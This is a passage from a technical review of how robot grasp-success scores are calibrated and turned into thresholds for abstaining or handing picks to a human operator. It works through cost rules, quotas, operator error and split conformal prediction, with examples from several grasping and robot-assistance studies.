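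Lei and colleagues report their physical trials only as counts (26 successes in 30 attempts), with no ECE in the paper or its appendix. Every method in that comparison used the calibrated model, and the methods differed only in how they chose camera views. The trials therefore can't show whether calibration helped on the real robot, or whether grasps scored 0.9 succeeded 90% of the time.

### A second network that flags bad scores

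A system needs information that the score lacks to separate grasps that share a score. Kaynar and colleagues trained a supervisor network to find grasps that another model, Contact-GraspNet, had scored too highly. The supervisor receives the proposed pose, 1,000 points of the surface around it, and a crop of the raw depth image. The crop matters because missing depth readings show up as holes in the image but disappear when software converts the image into points.

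Kaynar and colleagues computed the labels using accurate 3D models of the scenes. They took the grasps that Contact-GraspNet had scored above 0.4 on real depth images, and labelled a grasp overconfident if it needed a friction coefficient above 0.4 to hold, or if the gripper would collide or close on nothing. This label applies to single grasps, whereas calibration concerns groups, so even a calibrated scorer would produce some overconfident grasps. But more than 40% of the grasps that a calibrated scorer rated above 0.4 would be good, and here only 21% to 22% were.

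| Test images (computed labels) | Good grasps before filtering | Good grasps after filtering | Share of good grasps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinect camera | 21% of 31,843 | 57% of 7,266 | 61% |
| RealSense camera | 22% of 23,244 | 54% of 6,034 | 63% |

The supervisor's 82% accuracy on the Kinect images is only slightly better than the 79% it would have achieved by calling every grasp overconfident. The filtered sets are stronger evidence that the supervisor is useful. Passing the filter multiplied the odds that a grasp was good by about five on the Kinect images and about four on the RealSense images, but the filter also rejected nearly four in ten of the good grasps.

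This improves the ranking of grasps. The yes-or-no flag alone has an AUROC of about 0.75 on the Kinect grasps, though Kaynar and colleagues don't report how well the original scores ranked the same grasps. They also didn't measure calibration error. An engineer could turn the flag into probabilities by replacing it with the observed rates of meeting the friction criterion, 0.57 for grasps that pass and 0.11 for those that don't. The study included no robot trials to show how often such grasps hold.

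### Agreement among pose estimators

Joyce and colleagues used disagreement between models as the extra information. Three models estimate an object's pose (its position and rotation) from the same colour image, and one of them, the principal estimator, guides the grasp. A small network receives the differences between the principal estimate and each of the other two, six numbers per difference, and predicts the chance that the grasp will succeed. It doesn't receive the pose itself, because the images covered too few poses to learn from.

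The training outcomes came from about 3,000 simulated grasps per gripper on 15 objects, with pose estimates from real images. The baseline reduced each disagreement to a single average distance and predicted success when that distance was below a threshold. The table gives the share of correct success-or-failure predictions, averaged over objects and choices of principal estimator. The first row follows from the published success rates.

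| Predictor (simulated grasps) | Parallel gripper | Underactuated hand |
|---|---|---|
| Always the object's more common outcome | 75% | 80% |
| Threshold on average distance | 79.7% | 85.8% |
| One network per object | 85.4% | 89.1% |
| One network for all objects | 88.8% | 91.3% |
| One network for all objects and both grippers | 87.6% | 90.4% |

The best network makes fewer than half as many errors as a guess based on the object alone, so disagreement carries information about individual grasps. Keeping the six numbers separate probably helps because errors in position affected grasps more than errors in rotation. Pooling the objects' data also helped, but adding the second gripper's data did not. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Joyce and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on the test set.

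Accuracy measures neither calibration nor ranking over the full range of scores. A network that gave 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure would be 100% accurate but badly calibrated. Joyce and colleagues report no ECE or AUROC, so a robot that needs probabilities would still need a map fitted to outcomes. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all three estimators share. Shared mistakes seem likely along the camera's line of sight, where a colour image gives little information and where at least 80% of the position error lay.

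### Predicted variance and ensembles

Son, Kim and Oh, in *Risk-Aware Grasping in Cluttered Environments via Modeling Aleatoric Uncertainty*, worked with physical outcomes, from 11,210 picks logged at a logistics centre. Their 2026 network takes 13 summary features, such as how much the surface tilts and how much of the object is hidden. It outputs a success prediction *ŷ* and an uncertainty *s*, and minimises

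½ e^−*s* |*y* − *ŷ*| + ½ *s*

A large *s* reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but adds a penalty of its own, so the network should output one only where outcomes are hard to predict.

When outcomes are 0 or 1, this loss favors predictions of exactly 0 or 1, which can't serve as calibrated probabilities. If a share *p* of similar picks succeed, the average error is *p*(1 − *ŷ*) + (1 − *p*)*ŷ*. This is linear in *ŷ*, so it is lowest at *ŷ* = 1 if *p* is above one half and at *ŷ* = 0 if *p* is below. The best uncertainty satisfies e^*s* = min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is the chance that the prediction is wrong. The probability therefore ends up in the uncertainty output, and a well-calibrated ordinary classifier would already provide the same information.

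Son and colleagues' examples fit this account. They define σ² as e^*s*, so σ can't exceed 0.71 in the ideal case. In four picks that failed after the network had predicted success, σ was between 0.68 and 0.71, which implies odds close to even.

Discarding the most uncertain half of the test picks raised the share of correct predictions from 84.1% to over 94%. Son and colleagues call this share a success rate, but it includes picks that the network confidently and correctly predicted would fail. The increase shows that the less uncertain predictions were more likely to be right. It doesn't show that 94% of the remaining picks succeeded, and the paper gives no ECE. The network that predicts uncertainty was also more accurate than an ordinary network, at 84.1% compared with 82.8%, but the difference is about 29 picks out of 2,242 and could be chance.

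An ensemble, meaning several networks trained for the same task, measures a different kind of uncertainty. If three networks all give a grasp 0.5, the grasp may really succeed only half the time. If they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, at least two of them are wrong, and more data could show which. *Uncertainty-driven Exploration Strategies for Online Grasp Learning* (Shi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2023) used this distinction on a physical robot with a suction gripper. The robot picked unfamiliar objects from a bin, including transparent and curved ones, and an ensemble of three networks kept learning from the results.

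While learning, the robot chose grasps by predicted success plus an uncertainty bonus, so it favored the uncertain grasps that a cautious robot would avoid. When the bonus was the disagreement between the networks, the best version cleared over 90% of the objects in the test bins after roughly 500 practice grasps. When the bonus was the variance that the networks predicted for the outcomes, the robot did worse than the baselines, presumably because it kept retrying grasps that stayed unpredictable however much it learned.

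The gain came from new training data, and Shi and colleagues report success and clearing rates but no measure of calibration or ranking. The disagreement is a variance, so a robot would need a fitted function to convert it into a probability of failure.

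## Thresholds for abstention and operator handoff

Even with an accurate estimate of its probability of failure, a robot needs a rule for how much risk to accept. Abstention and operator handoff both avoid likely failures, but they take up someone's time, so a robot that requests help too often doesn't save any work.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a handoff costs *H* seconds of an operator's time and a failed grasp costs *F* seconds, for instance because someone has to retrieve a dropped parcel. Both costs are measured relative to a normal successful pick, and for now the operator always succeeds. If the chosen grasp succeeds with probability *p*, attempting it costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and handing it over costs *H*. The robot should act when (1 − *p*)*F* < *H*, which means when

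*p* > 1 − *H*/*F*

With 6 seconds per handoff and 30 per failure, the threshold is 0.8. At exactly that probability, both choices cost 6 seconds.

The abstention rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) sought to minimise the expected cost of a system that could refuse to read a character, giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Textbook versions of the rule set the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of a rejection to *c*, and accept a label only if its probability exceeds 1 − *c*. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use *c* = 0.2 as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.8.

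A robot that is 90% sure its grasp will fail still has an object to move, whereas a classifier that is equally sure of a negative label can simply output that label. The robot therefore hands over to the operator when its score is very low as well as when it is middling. Its threshold can also be below 0.5 if failures have minor consequences.

In the earlier set of 100 grasps, 50 are easy and succeed 90% of the time, and the other 50 are hard and succeed 50% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, the three scorers lead to very different costs.

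| Scorer | Score, easy | Score, hard | Handoffs | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100 | 0 | 600 s |
| B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | 30 | 900 s |
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 450 s |
| B, threshold moved to 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 50 | 5 | 450 s |

A leads to the best decision possible for a scorer that gives every grasp the same score, since attempting all of them would take 900 seconds. B ranks the grasps as well as C, but its overconfidence doubles the time, making it slower than the constant scorer.

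When a grasp's score falls on the wrong side of the threshold *t*, the robot wastes *F*|*p* − *t*| seconds, where *p* is the grasp's true chance of success. B wastes 9 seconds on each of the 50 hard grasps that it attempts but should hand over, and A wastes 3 seconds on each of the 50 easy grasps that it hands over but should attempt. Small errors close to the threshold hardly matter. For example, attempting a grasp with a true chance of 0.78 would waste only 0.6 seconds.

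### Where the scores have to be right

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule depends only on whether the probability is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. B can therefore match C without recalibration once B's threshold is 0.95. If the true chance of success rises with the score, the engineer needs to know only the score at which the success rate crosses 80%.

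Scorer D violates that condition because it gives the easy grasps 0.65 and the hard ones 0.75. At a threshold of 0.80, the robot hands every grasp to the operator, which takes 600 seconds. At 0.70, it attempts only the hard grasps, and the total rises to 1,050 seconds.

For B, any threshold between 0.90 and 0.99 gives the same result, because none of the 100 grasps has a score in that range. A real scorer would give some grasps scores in that range. The Platt curve fitted to B in the previous section reaches 80% success at a score of 0.976. If that curve is right, a grasp that B scores 0.96 succeeds only about 71% of the time, and a threshold of 0.95 would wrongly accept it.

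It is therefore better to choose the threshold from recorded outcomes than to assume a value. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) recommends combining the costs with the true and false positive rates measured at each possible threshold. With only two actions, an engineer can use a log to calculate the total cost at every threshold and choose the one with the lowest total, as long as the log includes outcomes for some low-scoring grasps that the robot would normally hand over.

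In the 2017 physical trials of Dex-Net 2.0, handing over every grasp that scored at or below 0.5 would have saved time in one trial and lost time in another, assuming 30 seconds per failure and 6 per handoff. In the trial with 40 household objects, 5 of the 31 grasps in that range failed. Those failures would take 150 seconds, while handing over all 31 grasps would take 186. With two more failures, handing them over would have been faster. In the trial with 10 household objects, 10 of the 21 low-scoring grasps failed, so the failures would take 300 seconds and the handoffs 126.

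A threshold tuned on past outcomes also has to change when the time penalties change. The next table keeps *F* at 30 seconds and varies the time penalty for a handoff. In the last column, B's adjusted threshold stays at 0.95.

| Cost of a handoff | Threshold | A | B | C | B, fixed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.93 | 200 s | 250 s | 200 s | 250 s |
| 6 s | 0.80 | 600 s | 900 s | 450 s | 450 s |
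| 12 s | 0.60 | 900 s | 900 s | 750 s | 750 s |
| 18 s | 0.40 | 900 s | 900 s | 900 s | 1,050 s |

C has the lowest cost in every row because the engineer can put the new costs into the formula and use the result directly. The fixed threshold works for handoffs that take between 3 and 15 seconds and is wrong outside that range. Calibration over the whole range of scores is therefore most useful to a team whose costs vary or that sells the same scorer to several warehouses.

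*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* notes that a single threshold assumes the scores are equally well calibrated everywhere. In the example with boxes and bottles, grasps scored 0.5 succeed 68% of the time on boxes and 32% on bottles. The time lost to a drop can also vary by object. If a dropped box loses only 15 seconds, the threshold for boxes is 0.6. Attempting the box grasps scored 0.5 would then lose 4.8 seconds each on average, while a handoff takes 6, but they go to the operator because C scores them below the threshold. Separate thresholds or calibration maps for each type of object would fix this, but both require grasp outcomes for each type.

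### Handing over a fixed share

A site with one operator may prefer to limit the number of calls, for example by handing over the 5% of grasps with the lowest scores. Chow also considered this version in 1957, seeking the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that the cost rule, a quota and a target failure rate all lead to the same kind of strategy. The system acts below some level of risk, abstains above it, and may choose at random exactly at that level. A quota requires only that the scores rank grasps correctly by risk.

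B and C therefore perform identically under a 5% quota. Each hands over five of the 50 hard grasps, chosen at random because their scores tie. On average, 27.5 of the other 95 grasps fail. The total time lost is 855 seconds, nearly twice as much as C loses under the cost rule, because the quota allows far too few handoffs for this mix of grasps.

The quota fixes the operator's load but lets the failure rate vary. If the next shift has 20 easy grasps and 80 hard ones, the robot still makes five calls, but the failure rate among attempted grasps rises from 29% to 42%. With C and the cost rule, the robot would make 80 calls, keep the failure rate at 10% and lose 540 seconds, compared with 1,215 under the quota.

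A manager might instead require that 85% of attempted grasps succeed. With C, the robot could then attempt all 50 easy grasps and seven of the hard ones, of which 48.5 would succeed on average. Random choice at the boundary is useful here because attempting all the hard grasps would bring the success rate below the target, while attempting none would leave out some grasps that the target allows. Unlike a quota, a target success rate requires either calibrated scores or measured outcomes.

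The lowest-scoring 5% of a day's grasps can't be identified until the day is over, so a working robot has to set its threshold from earlier scores. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, which does this under a supervision budget. It triggers a request for help when an ensemble of policies disagrees or when a learned estimate of task failure is high, and it sets both thresholds from quantiles of past values. If a dirty camera later lowers the scores, more than the intended share of grasps will fall below the threshold.

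### How many operators to employ

Miscalibrated scores can lead a manager to hire the wrong number of operators. Suppose a group of robots makes 6,000 picks an hour with the same mix of easy and hard grasps, and operators spend 6 seconds on each handoff and 30 seconds on each failure.

| Scorer | Operators implied by the scores | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2.75 | 15 |
| C | 7.5 | 7.5 |

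B's scores imply 330 failures an hour, but the robots produce 1,800. A manager who trusted the scores would hire three people for work that fully occupies 15. The number of handoffs would not reveal the mistake, because B makes none, as predicted, and all the extra work comes from unexpected failures.

Scores that are too low cause unnecessary handoffs instead. A scorer that gave the easy grasps 0.75 and the hard ones 0.5 would hand over every grasp and require ten operators, while C requires only 7.5 for the same picks.

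These are averages, and a site that hires exactly that many people will have long queues whenever calls bunch together. Suppose calls arrive at random and one operator handles them, with handling times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 seconds. If the operator is busy for a share *u* of the time, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 6*u*/(1 − *u*) seconds. The wait is 6 seconds at *u* = 0.5 and 24 seconds at *u* = 0.8, so a scorer that triggers 60% more calls than expected can quadruple the wait.

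### Waiting and operator error

Waiting for an operator makes a handoff take longer, which should lower the threshold. The table gives equal weight to a second of robot time and a second of operator time. In the last column, the robot also has to wait for someone after a failed grasp.

| Average wait | Threshold if only handoffs wait | Threshold if failures wait too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
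| 6 s | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 24 s | 0 | 0.44 |

A threshold of 0 means the robot should attempt everything, since a handoff is now as bad as a certain failure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* notes that most research assumes a constant rejection cost, but *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies from case to case. A robot could use this form to adjust its threshold to the current queue. A lower threshold would in turn shorten the queue by reducing the number of calls.

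Some robots can't wait safely for an operator. A robot that hasn't touched a parcel can stay still, but one that is lifting it may have to keep supporting the load. According to *Physical AI*, the handover delay needs an upper limit, and the robot needs a safe way to wait if that delay could exceed its safety margin. Cutting the power isn't always safe, because it may release the load.

Operators also make mistakes. If the operator fails with probability *e* and a failure costs the same whoever causes it, a handoff costs *H* + *eF*. The robot should then act when

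*p* > 1 − *e* − *H*/*F*

If the operator has a 5% error rate, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The relevant rate is the operator's error rate on picks the robot hands over. The operator's average over all picks could be misleading, because an item such as a half-hidden transparent bag may be hard for both the robot and a person.

Physical evidence on operator error is sparse. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) tested an operator who tightened bolts by remote control after the automatic driver had failed. The operator failed once and succeeded in 95% of the trials, which implies 20 trials. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 75% to 99.9%. If the same error rate applied to picking, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80.

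The failed trial ended when the remotely controlled robot collided with itself without the operator noticing. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), an operator steering a robot back to its starting posture made it collide with another robot. Such accidents may waste far more time than a dropped parcel. If 2% of handoffs caused an accident that wasted 300 seconds, the average time lost per handoff would rise from 6 seconds to 12, and the threshold would fall to 0.6.

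### Trying again and looking again

A failed grasp often leaves the object where it was, so the robot can try again or hand the pick over. If a miss adds 8 seconds and a handoff adds 6, a miss followed by a handoff adds 14 seconds, and the threshold drops to 1 − 6/14, or 0.57.

The success probability has to change after each failure. In the earlier example with identical-looking cartons, half of them dusty, grasps held 95% of the time on clean cartons and 55% on dusty ones, so the correct score for a first attempt is 0.75. After a miss, the carton has a 90% chance of being dusty, so the second attempt has a success probability of 0.59, just above the threshold. After two misses, the probability falls below the threshold, to 0.555, and the robot should hand the carton over to an operator. A scorer that receives only the image would give 0.75 every time, and the robot would keep trying.

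A second camera view is worth taking only if it could change the robot's decision. Suppose a hard grasp scores 0.5, and another view would revise the score to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. As before, a handoff takes 6 seconds and a failed grasp loses 30. Without the second view, the robot would hand over immediately and lose 6 seconds. With it, the robot would attempt the good grasps, losing an average of 3 seconds, and hand over the bad ones, losing 6, for an overall average of 4.5 seconds. The view is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 1.5 seconds. A view that could only change a score of 0.9 to 0.95 or 0.85 would be worth nothing, because the robot would attempt the grasp in either case.

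*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner with these choices built in. The robot looks for an object named in an instruction and can change its viewpoint, remove a cover, grasp or defer. The planner assigns a penalty of 1 to grasping the wrong object, 0.8 to deferring when the object is present, and at most 0.005 to a new viewpoint. If the robot is sure that the object is present, these penalties favour grasping a candidate over deferring once it has a 22% chance of being the right one by the robot's estimate, although an additional rule, described below, is much stricter.

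Koh and colleagues' system succeeded in 19 of 25 simulated episodes, compared with 12 for the best alternative, though it did not consistently beat simpler versions of itself. On a physical robot, it recovered from grasp failures that the researchers caused deliberately, but it wrongly gave up when they made a viewpoint change fail. The planner assigns every grasp of the right object the same 6/7 chance of success, so the probabilities that guide its decisions mainly concern which object to grasp. Koh and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee calibrated beliefs.

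### LM-Grasp: acting on the most confident scenes

Sarowar and Kim tested in more detail how pose uncertainty affects the decision to act. Their benchmark, LM-Grasp, combines real images with simulated grasp outcomes. It starts with the pose estimator FoundationPose. An estimate usually counts as accurate if its average error over points on the object is less than 10% of the object's diameter, and FoundationPose met this standard on 99.7% of the test images.

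A planner that treated the estimated pose as exact succeeded in 79.1% of the 2,579 test scenes, compared with 85.6% when it received the annotated pose. In 186 scenes, the estimate was off by 5% to 10% of the object's diameter, which still counts as accurate. The planner succeeded in 79.6% of these scenes with the estimated pose and 98.4% with the annotated pose.

Sarowar and Kim improved the planner by giving it a realistic distribution of pose errors. They recorded the estimator's errors on 8,942 annotated training images. For each new image, the method finds 64 training images of the same object in which the estimated pose fits the observed data in a similar way. It draws 16 of their errors and applies each one to the new estimate, which gives 16 possible poses. It then simulates all 16 grasp candidates at each pose under four physical conditions, for a total of 1,024 simulated grasps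 per scene.

The new planner raised the success rate to 85.9%. The new and old planners chose different grasps in 730 scenes. In 185 of these, only the new planner succeeded, and in nine, only the old one did. With the same number of simulated grasps, the exact-pose planner reached only 81.4%. Using errors recorded on the other 12 objects worked almost as well, at 85.4%. The main drawback is computing time, which rose from 0.7 to 10.3 processor-seconds per scene.

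Selective success at each level of coverage measures the quality of a threshold. It is the success rate among the cases in which the robot acts. The last two columns of the table use a rule called split conformal prediction, explained below.

| Method (simulated outcomes) | Success, all scenes | Success, most confident quarter | Coverage under the conformal rule | Success under the conformal rule |
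|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dex-Net 2.0 design, retrained | 63.7% | 90.2% | 61.1% | 83.1% |
| Network ensemble | 70.5% | 93.8% | 66.4% | 88.4% |
| Planner, exact pose | 79.1% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 90.4% |
| Planner, sampled poses | 85.9% | 98.8% | 84.9% | 97.2% |
| Planner, annotated pose | 85.6% | 98.4% | 85.4% | 97.4% |

The exact-pose planner ranks grasps within scenes better than the ensemble does, but it is less reliable on its most confident quarter. Reducing its coverage from 84.4% to 25% doesn't improve its success rate. Most of the grasps it accepts probably have the top score of 1, so choosing the most confident among them is close to choosing at random. Raising this robot's threshold would therefore increase handoffs without reducing failures per attempt.

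If each handoff takes 6 seconds and each failure takes 30, handoffs and failures under the conformal rule would take about 337 seconds per 100 scenes with the exact-pose planner and 162 with sampled poses. Both planners would hand over almost the same number of scenes, so sampling poses would save time mainly through fewer failures among the accepted grasps.

Sampled poses also outperformed the exact pose on 1,474 objects in more cluttered images that Sarowar and Kim had not used for tuning. The overall success rate was 75.0% with sampled poses and 68.3% with the exact pose. On the most confident quarter, the rates were 95.9% and 86.1%.

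They also tested a second view for the 22% of scenes with the lowest scores, which raised success over all scenes by 0.4 percentage points. If each failure takes 30 seconds, that gain saves about 0.55 seconds per extra view. Estimating the pose again takes roughly as long, 0.57 seconds, not counting any time to move the camera. The test took the camera's motion from annotations, so it doesn't show that a robot could get the same benefit.

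All these success rates are simulated, and the planners use the same simulator and physical assumptions as the evaluation. A real gripper would introduce errors that neither planner has sampled. The comparison between the planners is fair in this respect, but a physical robot would probably achieve less than 97.2%.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a set of cases with known outcomes to choose a threshold. In LM-Grasp, the set contains 2,600 scenes that Sarowar and Kim kept separate from training and testing. For each scene, the planner picks a grasp with score *s*, and the simulator supplies the outcome. The method then records how wrong the score was:

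*r* = 1 − *s* after a success, and *r* = *s* after a failure

For a permitted error rate *α* of 10%, the method sorts the 2,600 values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈2,601 × 0.9⌉ = 2,341 as the threshold *q*. For a new grasp, the prediction set includes "success" if 1 − *s* ≤ *q* and "failure" if *s* ≤ *q*. The set can contain one outcome, both or neither. A robot using the rule acts only when the set contains "success" alone.

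The method relies on an argument about ranks set out in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, its *r* is equally likely to take any of the 2,601 ranks. The chance that *r* is no larger than *q* is therefore at least 2,341/2,601, or 90%. The prediction set contains the true outcome whenever *r* is no larger than *q*, so the probability that it does, called the conformal coverage, is also at least 90%.

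This works even if the scores are badly calibrated. On the 100 invented grasps with *α* = 0.1, the method gives *q* = 0.90 for scorer B. The easy grasps, which score 0.99, get a set containing only success, while the hard ones, which score 0.90, get a set containing both outcomes. The robot therefore attempts only the easy grasps, as it would with scorer C. With scorer A, every set contains both outcomes, so the robot hands every grasp to the operator.

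The rule accepts grasps whose score is at least 1 − *q* and greater than *q*, so it is another threshold on the same scores and can't separate grasps that share a score. With *α* = 0.05, the exact-pose planner in LM-Grasp got no success-only sets because too many of its confident grasps had failed in the calibration scenes.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover accepted grasps

A conformal coverage of 90% means that, on average, at most 10% of all prediction sets miss the true outcome. It doesn't mean that 90% of accepted grasps succeed. Suppose a robot faces 1,000 scenes and accepts a grasp in 100 of them. If all 100 grasps fail and the other 900 prediction sets contain the true outcome, coverage is still exactly 90%.

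The guarantee does imply a weaker limit. Each accepted grasp that fails is a case in which the set missed the outcome, so such grasps can make up at most a share *α* of all scenes. If the robot accepts a share *κ* of the scenes, then

failure rate among accepted grasps ≤ *α*/*κ*

For the planner with sampled poses, this limit is 0.1/0.849, or 11.8%, so at least 88.2% of the accepted grasps should succeed. The limit for the exact-pose planner is almost the same. A planner that succeeds 97.2% of the time and one that succeeds 90.4% of the time would therefore both satisfy the guarantee. If a robot accepted only a fifth of the scenes, half of its attempts could fail without exceeding the limit.

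Even this limit requires exchangeable scenes. The LM-Grasp images come from video, split into blocks of 50 consecutive frames, so the 2,600 calibration scenes contain much less information than 2,600 independent scenes would. For this reason, Sarowar and Kim do not claim the guarantee and present the success rates only as measurements. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lists similar problems for robots in general, including dependent data, changing conditions and outcomes that are only sometimes observed.

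Conformal coverage is guaranteed only as an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage from a single small set can fall well below the target. Koh and colleagues allow a grasp only when a conformal set leaves exactly one candidate that fits the instruction, and they set the cutoff from 20 calibration episodes. With 20 exchangeable cases and a 90% target, about one calibration set in 20 would give coverage below 78%. With 400 cases, that threshold would be about 87%. Koh and colleagues had also inspected their 20 episodes during development, and they claim no guarantee.

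Conformal prediction can guarantee a success rate for the robot and operator together. If the operator always succeeds, the only failures are accepted grasps that fail, which occur in at most 10% of all scenes. The exact-pose planner would fail in 8.1% of the LM-Grasp scenes, and the planner with sampled poses would fail in 2.4%.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applies this kind of guarantee to plans instead of grasps. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes several next steps, such as putting the metal bowl or the plastic bowl in the microwave. Conformal prediction removes the unlikely options. If one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose. To guard against an unlucky calibration set, Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the cutoff so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of calibration sets of that size.

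In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a physical robot, with a target of 75%, KnowNo's plan was right in 76% of trials and the robot completed the task in 74%. It asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. With a physical robot in an office kitchen and a target of 85%, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that the person answers correctly. It doesn't cover failed grasps, so a robot would need a separate estimate of grasp success to account for the 11-point gap between correct plans and completed tasks in the kitchen.

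### Handoffs on physical robots

Huang and colleagues used confidence scores to raise task success in simulation, but the physical handoff studies from 2025 and 2026 use simpler triggers. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, a robot collects rubbish, and a remote operator takes over after it fails, for example to pick up a bottle that the robot dropped. Waiting for a failure avoids unnecessary calls, but the robot loses time to each failure. With the values used above, this trigger would save time on the easy grasps and lose time on the hard ones.

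*REALM* (2025), a study of how people assist robots, includes a comparison method that requests remote control when the variance of the robot's proposed actions exceeds a threshold. The researchers set it to 0.3 by trial, so that operators could help when needed without getting too many mistaken requests. This is reasonable for a user study, but it doesn't link the threshold to a probability of failure or to the burden of a request. The bolting study tested whether an operator could finish the job, but it didn't test when the robot should request help.

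None of these studies tests whether the scores used to decide on a handoff match physical success rates. Koh and colleagues ran physical trials, but those trials concern deferral and recovery, and the planner assigns every correct grasp the same probability of success.

A useful first test could cover only scores near the threshold. For a threshold of 0.8, a team could attempt about 250 grasps scored between 0.75 and 0.85, including those the robot would normally hand over. If the attempts were independent, this would measure the success rate to within about 5 percentage points. A success rate of 60% would mean that these attempts take about 6 seconds longer on average than handoffs, so the threshold should be higher.
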